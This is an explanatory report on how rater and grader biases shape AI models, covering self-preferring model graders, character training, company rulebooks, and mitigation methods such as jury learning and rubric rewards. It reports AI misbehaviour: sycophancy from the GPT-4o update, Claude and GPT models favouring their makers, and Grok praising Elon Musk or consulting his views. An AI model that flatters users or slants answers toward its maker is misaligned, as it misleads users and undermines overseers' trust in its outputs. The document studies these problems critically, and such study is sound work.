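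Two people labelled some of the pairs without knowing the source of each answer. Adjusting for the verdicts they agreed on did not shrink the effect, so graders are unlikely to have favoured their own family's answers because those answers were better. On average, graders assigned about twice the probability per word fragment to text from their own family as to other text, and adjusting for this familiarity removed 61% of the family effect.

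This doesn't settle whether the effect is favouritism. A model gives high probability to phrasing it would use and to conclusions it would reach, and related models may share both.

The newest comparison with people, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve combinations of a grader and a related model, the grader favoured the related model more than both the people and unrelated graders did. The effect was clearest for overall quality and for how natural an answer sounded, where taste matters a lot.

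Graders also favour models trained on the graders' own output, which developers often use as cheap training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports an average bias score of 23.6% when the grader had written the training data for the model it was grading. The score was 19.3% when the data came from a model derived from the grader, 8.9% when it came from another model in the grader's series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family.

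Reward models may have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can favour the style of the model it came from, and so give a related chatbot higher rewards than its answers deserve. The bias is hard to remove because style and content are entangled.

### How character training works

Developers also use a model's own rankings to shape its character, meaning its stable traits, manner and values. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes how the company first did this with Claude 3:

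1. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. One trait says that Claude doesn't just tell people what it thinks they want to hear.
2. Claude wrote messages that a person might send and that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude.
3. Claude read the traits and wrote several replies to each message.
4. Claude ranked its replies by how well they matched the traits.
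5. Anthropic trained a preference model, another name for a reward model, on the rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits.

No person ranked the replies. Amanda Askell, who worked on the traits, said in an interview quoted in RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* that the method was similar to Anthropic's earlier training from written principles, but "without any human data".

Anthropic's preferences still shaped Claude through the list of traits. The company considered having Claude adopt each user's views, hold middle-of-the-road views or claim to have none, and rejected all three. It mostly chose broad traits, such as curiosity, over specific opinions. Researchers also checked closely how each trait changed Claude's behaviour and adjusted the list. Employees therefore still judged Claude's answers, but they assessed the overall result rather than choosing between replies as outside raters would.

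Anthropic's methods have since changed, and ranking is now one part of a larger process. In a 2026 post, Anthropic describes training Claude on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, examples of good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks.

### An open version without self-ranking

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training. They gave three small models 11 characters, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, along with prompts to bring out its traits.

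A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered the prompts in character, and the small model answered the same prompts without instructions. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model towards GLM's replies and away from its own. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these. The small model never ranked anything, so the experiment doesn't test Anthropic's self-ranking step.

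The three models' rankings of about 150 traits, ordered by how often each model expressed them, correlated at 0.44 before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving character. A written list can therefore override much of what a model was like before, though the models may also have become more alike because they all learned from GLM.

Training the models on their own text further strengthened the characters they had started to learn. The researchers had each original model answer a prompt in its usual style, then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier recognised the intended character in Llama's continuations with a score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.79 when Llama had learned only from GLM's replies. Training on self-written text can also add details that nobody specified. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language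 Assistant Meta AI".

GLM supplied the replies that the models were trained on, and also judged which traits the trained models expressed. The study on preference leakage suggests that this is risky, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge possible "bias and circularity".

### What self-ranking could reinforce

When Claude ranks only its own replies, a preference for its own text over other models' can't affect the order, but its interpretation of the traits can. Anthropic's 2024 list of traits includes both warmth and honesty. If a man who missed his sister's wedding asks for advice, one reply may be warmer and another franker. The list doesn't specify which should rank higher, so Claude's existing leaning toward warmth or frankness may determine the order.

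The effect of a small preference could build up over several rounds of training. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a 60% preference for agreeing replies raised their share of a model's answers from 30% to 76%. If the new model ranked its own replies with the same preference and the developer trained it again in the same way, the share would reach 96%.

Familiarity could have a similar effect. If graders favour text they find predictable, a model will tend to rank its most typical replies highest, and training will make its replies even more typical. The model also writes the messages and all the candidate replies, so it can't reward a kind of reply it never produces.

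No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of self-ranking on a model's character. *Open Character Training* leaves out self-ranking, and Meta's rubric experiment varied the values in the rubric, not the relation between the grader and the model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes reinforcement learning in which a grader applies a constitution, but it was designed to test whether the resulting character survives later training that rewards the opposite behaviour.

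Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same traits, messages and replies, using the model's own rankings for one copy and rankings by people or unrelated models for the other. They could then compare the copies on traits that weren't used in training.

Experiments with artificial preferences show that a grader's preferences can pass to the model it grades. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the grader was the student's own base model with an added preference for an animal, such as elephants. It scored the student's lists of invented words or numbers, which had nothing to do with animals. The study reports that the student still picked up the preference from the scores, measured mainly by the probability it gave the animal's name in answers about its preferences. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased grader could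 pass on traits just by choosing between answers, even though each choice gives the student only one bit of information.

Those researchers gave the grader a preference that the student lacked. In character training, the grader and the student start with the same leanings, so the open question is whether repeated ranking strengthens those leanings. Anthropic's researchers might notice such a change when they check Claude's behaviour, but they would have less reason to correct it if they liked the result.

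## Company documents and public incidents

Anthropic's researchers check how character training has changed Claude, so its own employees decide whether Claude's answers about Anthropic are acceptable. OpenAI's employees write and approve the rules for ChatGPT's answers about OpenAI. Neither company publishes its staff's verdicts on individual answers. Both have described how they chose their early raters and the rules they train their models to follow, and public failures have revealed a little more.

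### Choosing raters who agree with the staff

In 2022, OpenAI described the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI compared their choices with those of its own researchers. It aimed for at least 75% agreement on each task but did not apply the cutoff strictly. It also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts.

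A test like this selects for both competence and shared taste, and the score doesn't separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 comparisons, 60 with a clear right answer and 40 that are matters of taste. A careful candidate who gets all 60 right but shares the researchers' taste on only 13 of the others scores 73% and fails. A less careful candidate who gets 51 right and shares their taste on 30 scores 81% and passes.

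OpenAI had some evidence that the screening mattered little. Raters it hired without the test preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% against 73%), so the test had not produced an unusually uniform group. But these comparisons covered prompts of all kinds and can't show how either group would have judged an answer that criticised OpenAI. The researchers acknowledged that they were training the model partly towards their own preferences, and so indirectly towards their employer's.

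Anthropic gave its early raters more freedom than OpenAI did. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its researchers wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did not select workers for agreement with the staff, and later found that the two groups agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The staff's taste therefore had less direct influence on the ratings, and the workers' own beliefs and interests had more.

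Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied raters' freedom to choose between replies in Anthropic's dataset and in a second one about safety. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration. Raters may pick different replies because one cares most about accuracy, another wants people to see a doctor and a third wants to calm the user, but the data record only the choice. They found that raters had a lot of freedom and often used it arbitrarily. They compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles but whose decisions others can review.

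They also found that reward models trained on human choices could match the raters' priorities closely, but that RLHF did not reliably pass those priorities on to the language model. A staff-approved pool of raters may therefore influence a reward model more strongly than the chatbot trained with it.

### Who writes the rules

Written rules move some of this freedom from the raters to the rules' writers. Anthropic's first substantive constitution for Claude, published in 2023, was a list of short instructions for a model grader. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic took the constitution's values from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules that DeepMind had written for its Sparrow chatbot. This let the company defend its choice of sources instead of each rule, although it still picked which parts to use. In Anthropic's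 description, which Buyl and colleagues quote, the grader applied one principle at a time. That leaves open which principle should take priority when two conflict.

The philosopher Amanda Askell is the main author of the current constitution. She drew on the work of several colleagues. The document addresses Claude directly, whereas the 2023 rules addressed a grader, and it relies more on explanation than on fixed rules. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the draft. The models could not give as independent a view as the experts because Anthropic had trained them, and the company concedes in the constitution that Claude's endorsement is weak evidence that the text is right.

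More people write OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that any employee can propose changes and dozens have contributed text. Research, safety, legal and communications staff all have a say. Lawyers know things about liability that a researcher may not, and their job is also to protect the company. OpenAI reports that many changes began with public feedback, but employees approve the final wording.

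### The maker's interests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) refers to the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised it again in December 2025 and August 2026. Both announcements in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention small edits but list no change to the rules discussed here. The table compares these rules with the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026.

| Subject | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
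|---|---|---|
| Harm to the company | Claude should weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic | Protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm is a goal of the company, stated in the overview |
| The company's revenue | Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, but should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps people | The model must not pursue revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal |
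| Criticism of the company | The general rule against privileging Anthropic applies | The model should write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one |
| Its own consciousness | Anthropic is uncertain and does not want a confident denial | The model should make no confident claim either way, and should not raise the subject unprompted |

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to criticise them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a critique of the company's decision not to release all its models openly. The approved answer starts writing the critique, and the rejected one refuses because OpenAI made the assistant. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should help a journalist with a story about Anthropic's failings if it would help with the same story about another company.

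Cases where nobody asks for criticism are harder. Suppose a user wants to know whether a company's safety record is good. A model could answer politely, without refusing anything, and still omit two embarrassing episodes. Anthropic's instruction to weigh reputational harm concerns harm from Claude's own misconduct, such as defaming someone. It doesn't justify hiding the episodes. But a model has to learn that distinction from training, and it could easily learn a broader habit of protecting Anthropic's reputation.

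OpenAI's document has a similar weak point. The company's goals appear in an overview, which OpenAI says is not meant as a direct instruction to the model but should help resolve ambiguity elsewhere. OpenAI also instructs the model to consider the plausible preferences of everyone involved, including OpenAI, when it interprets a request. The company's interests could therefore influence responses in unclear cases, despite explicit rules against promoting them.

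OpenAI is stricter and more specific about sales. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. The user mainly wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. A reply that urges the user to upgrade breaks the rule. The model may still recommend a paid plan when it clearly suits the user's aims.

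Betley and colleagues think this difference may help explain why, in their audits, Claude models favoured their maker and GPT models mostly did not. They consider Claude's bias an unintended result of balancing several considerations, since Anthropic also ranks honesty among Claude's most important values. Their explanation is plausible, but two companies are too few to test it. OpenAI's models also went easier on OpenAI in the study of bad news, so an explicit rule evidently doesn't prevent every kind of favouritism.

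Company documents are poor evidence of what models currently do. OpenAI usually describes behaviour it expects its models to reach within about three months, and it lists several reasons why they fall short, including training that accidentally teaches the wrong thing. Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the gap between how it intends its models to behave and how they do.

### What a model should say about its own consciousness

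A company that sells a chatbot can gain from any answer the chatbot gives about whether it is conscious. If the chatbot denies it, customers have no reason to worry about how they treat it, and the company avoids duties that might limit how it trains, copies or retires its models. If the chatbot hints that it has feelings, it may seem more advanced and keep lonely users talking for longer. An uncertain answer commits the company to very little and can make the company look thoughtful. It can also bring publicity. Fortune mentioned the possibility that Claude is conscious in the headline of *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026).

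Developers have relevant knowledge that outsiders may lack, such as whether they trained a model to deny having feelings. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so a developer's judgment is especially hard to separate from its stake in the answer.

In 2023, Anthropic instructed the grader, among other things, to choose the reply least likely to imply that the model had feelings, opinions or a life history. In the 2026 constitution, Anthropic writes that it could train Claude to confidently deny having moral status (roughly, that its interests matter for their own sake), but that the evidence doesn't support such confidence. If Claude's answers became more open between those dates, the change in the rules could explain it without any discovery about Claude. Anthropic likewise does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because they depend on training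 text that includes the constitution.

OpenAI rejects both confident claims and confident denials that its model is conscious or has feelings. When a user asks whether the model is conscious, a flat "no" counts as a violation, and the approved reply explains that the question is debated. In another example, a sad user asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI faults a reply that claims to be sad too for pretending to have feelings, and a reply that denies having feelings for being unnatural and lacking in empathy. The company calls its default on consciousness a practical choice and believes that it reflects scientific consensus. It also believes that the default gives people who are learning about AI a safer starting point and is easy for researchers to remove, which are reasons to train the answer whether or not it is true.

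The most public disagreement over model welfare in 2026 has been between Anthropic and Microsoft. In October, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* that Anthropic would ban sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, while still allowing ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain about its models' moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because, he argued, models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

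Suleyman's warning about control is separate from his claim about consciousness, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether models suffer. Each company's position also serves its own interests to some extent. Microsoft avoids obligations towards a product it sells, and Anthropic strengthens its reputation for caution, though it also accepts some restrictions on its customers. These interests are a reason to examine both arguments closely, but they don't show that either is mistaken. The public statements don't reveal which answers about consciousness raters or model graders reward at either company.

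### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 and said users' ratings were partly to blame, so the incident is better evidence than these documents of how ratings affect models in practice.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising foolish ideas. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's system instructions as a quick fix, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

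OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. It said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI thought that each change might have contributed to the problem, and believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem.

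The formula from the section on training shows how this could happen without any single signal being very strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, that agreeing replies score 0.6 lower than correcting ones on the main reward, and that β is 5. Training on this reward alone cuts agreement to about 2%. Now suppose 70% of users prefer the agreeing reply, which gives it an advantage of 0.85 in a reward based on their ratings. The last column of the table gives the chatbot's rate of agreement after training on a weighted average of the two rewards.

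| Weight on users' ratings | Combined advantage of agreeing | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.60 | 2% |
| 20% | −0.31 | 8% |
| 50% | +0.13 | 44% |

When users' ratings have a weight of 20%, the combined reward still penalises agreement, but the chatbot agrees four times as often as it would without those ratings. A developer that checked only whether its reward penalised sycophancy would miss the change.

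People who press the thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts, so the episode fits the conjecture that prompt authors' ratings make models more sycophantic. But this is only one company's diagnosis. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. It is also unclear whether outside raters would have rewarded the same replies less.

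According to OpenAI, the small number of users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers, who were not asking about their own lives, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February. OpenAI has an interest in how it explains its own failure, but these admissions are unflattering enough to make its account fairly credible.

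OpenAI still adjusts ChatGPT in response to its users. According to the release notes, an update in March 2026 "directly reflects user feedback" on matters such as tone and relevance. Later that month, the company reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. OpenAI didn't explain in the notes where the teasers came from, so they can't be counted as another problem caused by user ratings. User feedback may have helped remove them, since people can complain about flattery and gimmicks as well as reward them.

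### Grok and Elon Musk

The chatbot Grok has repeatedly favoured Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it. Three incidents in 2025 look similar but had different causes, and xAI has not traced any of them to raters.

In February, users discovered that Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, as TechCrunch reported in *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump and Musk*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture had added it without asking anyone, and that the company had removed it.

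That was a system instruction, text that a company places ahead of the user's message. It takes effect immediately and involves no training, so the incident isn't evidence about ratings. If Babuschkin's account is right, though, a single employee could change what Grok told its users about the company's owner. OpenAI has publicly promised never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, which would rule out an instruction like this one.

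In the second incident, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering, as the Associated Press reported in July in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Simon Willison, a software developer, asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel".

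According to xAI, when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system instructions to discourage this. Willison had found no instruction telling Grok to consult Musk, and he noticed that the search depended on the wording of the question. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer without looking up Musk.

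This resembles the experiments in which models favoured whatever company they were told had made them. Training must have played some part, since a model learns in training how to reason about its identity. But training includes pretraining text and many tasks besides rating answers, and xAI's account contains no sign that raters rewarded answers for matching Musk's views.

In November, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. The Guardian's headline was *Elon Musk's Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci*. Musk said that people had used adversarial prompts to manipulate Grok into making "absurdly positive" statements about him. Some users did try to trick Grok, and invented increasingly silly contests for him to win. But several of the questions that news organisations quoted simply compared Musk with somebody else, and a neutral chatbot should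 handle those easily.

The cause of the November answers is the least certain of the three. They could have come from a system instruction, from search results full of admiring posts, or from training that rewarded praise of Musk. Ratings could be responsible only in the last case. To find out, xAI would have to run the same model without its instructions and without search. If the praise continued, the company could look for it in the preference pairs.

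Incidents like these show that a company's interests can influence its model's answers. The GPT-4o incident also shows that users' ratings can contribute to a failure in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. These incidents don't show how often such problems occur. The public noticed Grok's claim that Musk is fitter than a professional basketball player because it was obviously absurd from a single answer. Nobody would notice from one answer that a model had moved a forecast five points in its maker's favour, and researchers detected such a shift only by collecting thousands of answers. The known incidents are therefore probably cruder than typical cases. They also come disproportionately from companies whose chatbots post in public or whose users examine them closely.

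### Developers' reports on their own models

Companies also judge themselves in the reports they publish with new models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares 186 of these reports with 248 later sources, most of them independent. The paper scores each document on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label data. A subject scores 0 if the document doesn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results detailed enough to interpret.

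The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. After statistical adjustment for differences between providers and years, the developers' odds of a higher score were 9 to 106 times lower, depending on the subject.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for studies of the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. This excluded outsiders who never studied a subject such as bias, whereas developers who never mentioned it scored 0. If developers and outsiders were equally thorough and scored 2.6 whenever they evaluated a subject, but only 30% of developers' reports covered it, developers would average 0.78, almost exactly the published figure. Part of the gap in detail is real, however, because few developers' reports reached the top score on any subject and many contained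 only vague mentions.

Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people who worked for developers, all of them anonymous, give better evidence of a motive. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The same person described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff and of good tests. Companies paid most attention to hateful and other sensitive content, which one interviewee linked to fear of reputational damage. Self-interest can therefore lead companies to test more as well as less.

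Reporting on environmental costs declined after 2023. A lack of methods is an unlikely explanation, since developers had reported these costs before. Meta also reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. But average scores for reporting on bias across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, though the later quarter included only 11 models.

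The researchers scored how much the reports disclosed. They did not check whether the evaluations were sound, or whether developers reported more favourable results than outsiders did for the same model. Some of the researchers had helped build models or write evaluations that the study scored. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to every model and evaluation.

Outsiders can do only part of this work. They can test a released model for bias as well as its developer can, and sometimes better. But only the developer knows how much electricity the training used, or how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay. Just 8% of the developers' reports covered the labour behind data and content moderation. Outside studies added almost nothing, because the companies with a stake in the answer held nearly all the information.

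## Which rating procedures reduce the effect

A developer can change who rates, what the raters see, what question they answer, or how their answers become rewards. Researchers have measured how some of these changes affect ratings and trained models to test a few. The rest have only been proposed. A procedure that makes ratings fairer won't necessarily make a chatbot fairer by the same amount, because training can amplify a bias in the ratings or nearly remove it.

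### Separating prompt authors from raters

A developer who wants less flattery could use outside raters instead of asking people to rate advice about themselves. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, a model trained on the outside raters' choices should flatter less, but no study described here has tested this.

Excluding raters with a stake in an answer also excludes many of the people who know most about the harm it can do. The man who missed his sister's wedding, for instance, knows the facts of the quarrel better than any outsider.

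One answer to this objection is to have affected people report effects and outsiders judge disputed claims. The man would say whether a reply got his circumstances right and whether he could act on it. Outside raters would read his comments and judge whether the reply should have excused him. For a hateful comment, members of the target group could explain what a phrase means and how people use it against them, while others checked any factual claims in the comment.

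Nobody has tested this split in the research covered here, and self-interest can also bias reports of effects. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants often felt best understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so asking raters whether they felt understood would still reward flattery. It is probably safer to ask whether the reply misstated or ignored something the user had written.

The split also suits some subjects better than others. It works well for a question like whether a vaccine causes a disease, because the answer doesn't depend on how the asker feels about it. Outsiders have little to judge separately when the question is whether a remark is degrading, since that depends a good deal on what the remark does to the people it is aimed at. The developer would also have to pay two sets of raters, and one set would be reading about strangers' private lives.

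### Choosing the panel

When labels concern particular groups, a developer can choose how many raters to recruit from each group and report each group's labels separately. Separate reporting takes little extra work once the developer knows who belongs to which group. In the earlier example, 70% of a target group and 40% of other raters called a comment toxic. If one rater in ten belongs to the target group, the pooled figure is 43%, and readers can't tell from it that the groups disagreed. Even with separate figures, the developer still has to decide whether a filter should block the comment.

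*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. Its classifier predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The person running it decides what kinds of rater should sit on a jury, which usually has twelve members. The system then draws many juries that fit that description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

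Suppose the system predicts that, on a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters would give a comment about Black people an average rating of 1.6 and other raters would give it 0.7 (both numbers are invented). A jury finds the comment toxic if the jurors' average rating is above 1.

| Black jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.78 | not toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.00 | not toxic |
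| 5 | 7 | 1.08 | toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.15 | toxic |

The verdict changes at the fifth seat. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that reverses the decision, which shows a moderator how much the decision depends on who is on the panel. The jury can also vary by subject. For example, a news site might reserve four seats for women when an article is about women's rights.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for every rater. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from identifying individual raters. This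 fits the other evidence that group membership alone predicts little.

The researchers then asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments.

Jury learning's different verdicts aren't necessarily better, since the study had no independent standard for what is toxic. The method can't separate a group's knowledge from its interest, so giving the group more seats gives both more influence. Whoever assigns the seats has a lot of power and may well work for the platform. Raters have to disclose traits such as their race and politics. Small groups can also run out of jurors, and the test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. The method has worked for a toxicity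 classifier, but the study didn't use it to train a chatbot.

### Asking raters to predict other people's judgments

A developer could keep the same raters but ask them how other people would judge the replies. A man whose sister is angry with him, for example, would choose the reply he thinks most readers would find fair. This might separate what he believes about a reply from what he wants to hear, as long as he doesn't assume that everyone would side with him.

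Asking raters to predict the majority's verdict loses information about coded insults. A Jewish rater who recognises the triple parentheses around a name as antisemitic probably also knows that most people don't. She would correctly predict that the majority will find the comment harmless, and the data would not show that she recognised the insult.

Drazen Prelec and colleagues developed a survey method that can select the right answer when most people choose the wrong one. It asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 40% of raters recognise an insult in a comment and call the comment hateful, and they predict that 20% of all raters will do so. The 60% who miss the insult predict 5%. The average prediction is 11% (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5), which is below the actual 40%, so the method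 picks "hateful" although most raters chose the other answer. On questions with known answers, such as whether a city is a state capital, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

Self-interest can produce the same pattern. If 40% of raters object to a fair criticism of their own group, and they know that other people won't, their answer will also be surprisingly popular. The method finds opinions that their holders know are uncommon, whether those opinions rest on knowledge or self-interest. None of the studies covered here tested the method on chatbot replies.

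*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju) proposes looking for bias by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with how they label text about it. If a rater finds bias only in articles she disagrees with, the developer could give her labels on that topic less weight. This would sometimes penalise experts, because they usually have opinions about their subject.

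### Hiding names

Hiding the names of models and companies takes little effort and keeps raters from deliberately favouring their employer's model. It also ended the coding agents' label bias in the grading test by Betley and colleagues.

Blinding raters does not help when the answer is about their own company. An OpenAI employee who rates a reply about OpenAI's safety record can see which company it describes, and replacing the name with an invented one would make the facts impossible to check. The developer also can't hide a prompt from a rater who wrote it.

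A model grader may also favour familiar phrasing even when no names are shown. *Beyond the Surface* reports that rewriting different models' answers into a common style reduced self-preference. This is about as close as anyone can get to blinding a model grader. Training two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both, which is consistent with familiarity being part of the cause. But rewriting takes another model call for every answer, and it may remove differences in clarity that should affect the rating.

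### Training raters and changing the question

A developer can also teach raters to apply a standard instead of following their own reactions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, who labelled 200 posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its members agreed with one another far more often (κ = 0.78). The third had little instruction, and its members disagreed about much the same posts as the first group.

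Detailed rules left raters less room for their own beliefs and interests. But such rules shift influence from raters to the rule writers, who may work for the company that sells the model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simple computer game to test both training and question wording. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants chose between two short drives. They could judge a drive by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions. These standards can conflict, for example when a vehicle picks up a coin while heading away from the goal.

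People trained in either standard followed it more closely than untrained people (p < 0.01 for both, with ten people in each group). In another experiment, participants learned a standard in this game and then rated drives in a different game. Those who had learned to count points still followed their standard more closely than the control group, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired the second group. Untrained participants already tended to judge decisions, which also left less room for improvement.

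Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, and compared with asking which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices significantly toward counting points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage one standard moved people significantly toward another.

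The researchers also used people's choices to train programs to play the game. Most of the interventions helped, but teaching people to count points produced programs that played worse than those trained on the choices of people who weren't taught, even though the people who were taught had followed the instructions well. A developer therefore needs to check the trained model as well as the raters.

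These experiments show that people can adopt a standard, but the participants had no reason to care where the vehicle went. A man rating advice about his own marriage might find it much harder to stick to a standard. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, for example, asking about helpfulness did not remove the sycophantic chatbot's advantage. Training of this kind also asks raters to set aside their own reactions, whereas the interviews by Munir and colleagues encouraged raters to draw on their experience.

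### Rubrics that cannot reward a listed fault

Instead of changing the ratings, a developer can restrict what the reward model learns from them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments. A grader scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

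reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

To find starting weights, the researchers had three openly available models rank candidate answers using the constitution as a guide, then calculated the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the sycophancy weight was positive for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings evidently favoured sycophantic answers, and an ordinary reward model could have learned this preference without anybody noticing.

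The developer can correct such a weight directly or require in advance that good qualities never have negative weights and faults never have positive ones. The table applies invented weights and scores to two replies to the man who missed the wedding.

| Item | Weight | Reassuring reply | Frank reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
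| Reward | | 1.9 | 1.5 |

If the sycophancy weight can't rise above zero, the reassuring reply's reward drops to 1.3 and the frank reply scores higher. But the developer would also have to recalculate the other weights, and the rankings would still favour flattering replies, which tend to be warm. If the weight on warmth rose to 0.45, the reassuring reply would again score higher, by 1.75 to 1.65. The reward could therefore still favour sycophancy indirectly, through traits that usually accompany it.

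Gaebler and colleagues trained three models on the highest-scoring answers, then asked them to rate a text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty for sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained. Restricting the signs of the weights gave similar results overall.

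In a separate experiment, researchers altered a growing share of the preferences to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the chatbots, but the rubric-based ones largely did not, with or without restricted signs. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefited, so the reward model had little means of learning the stereotype.

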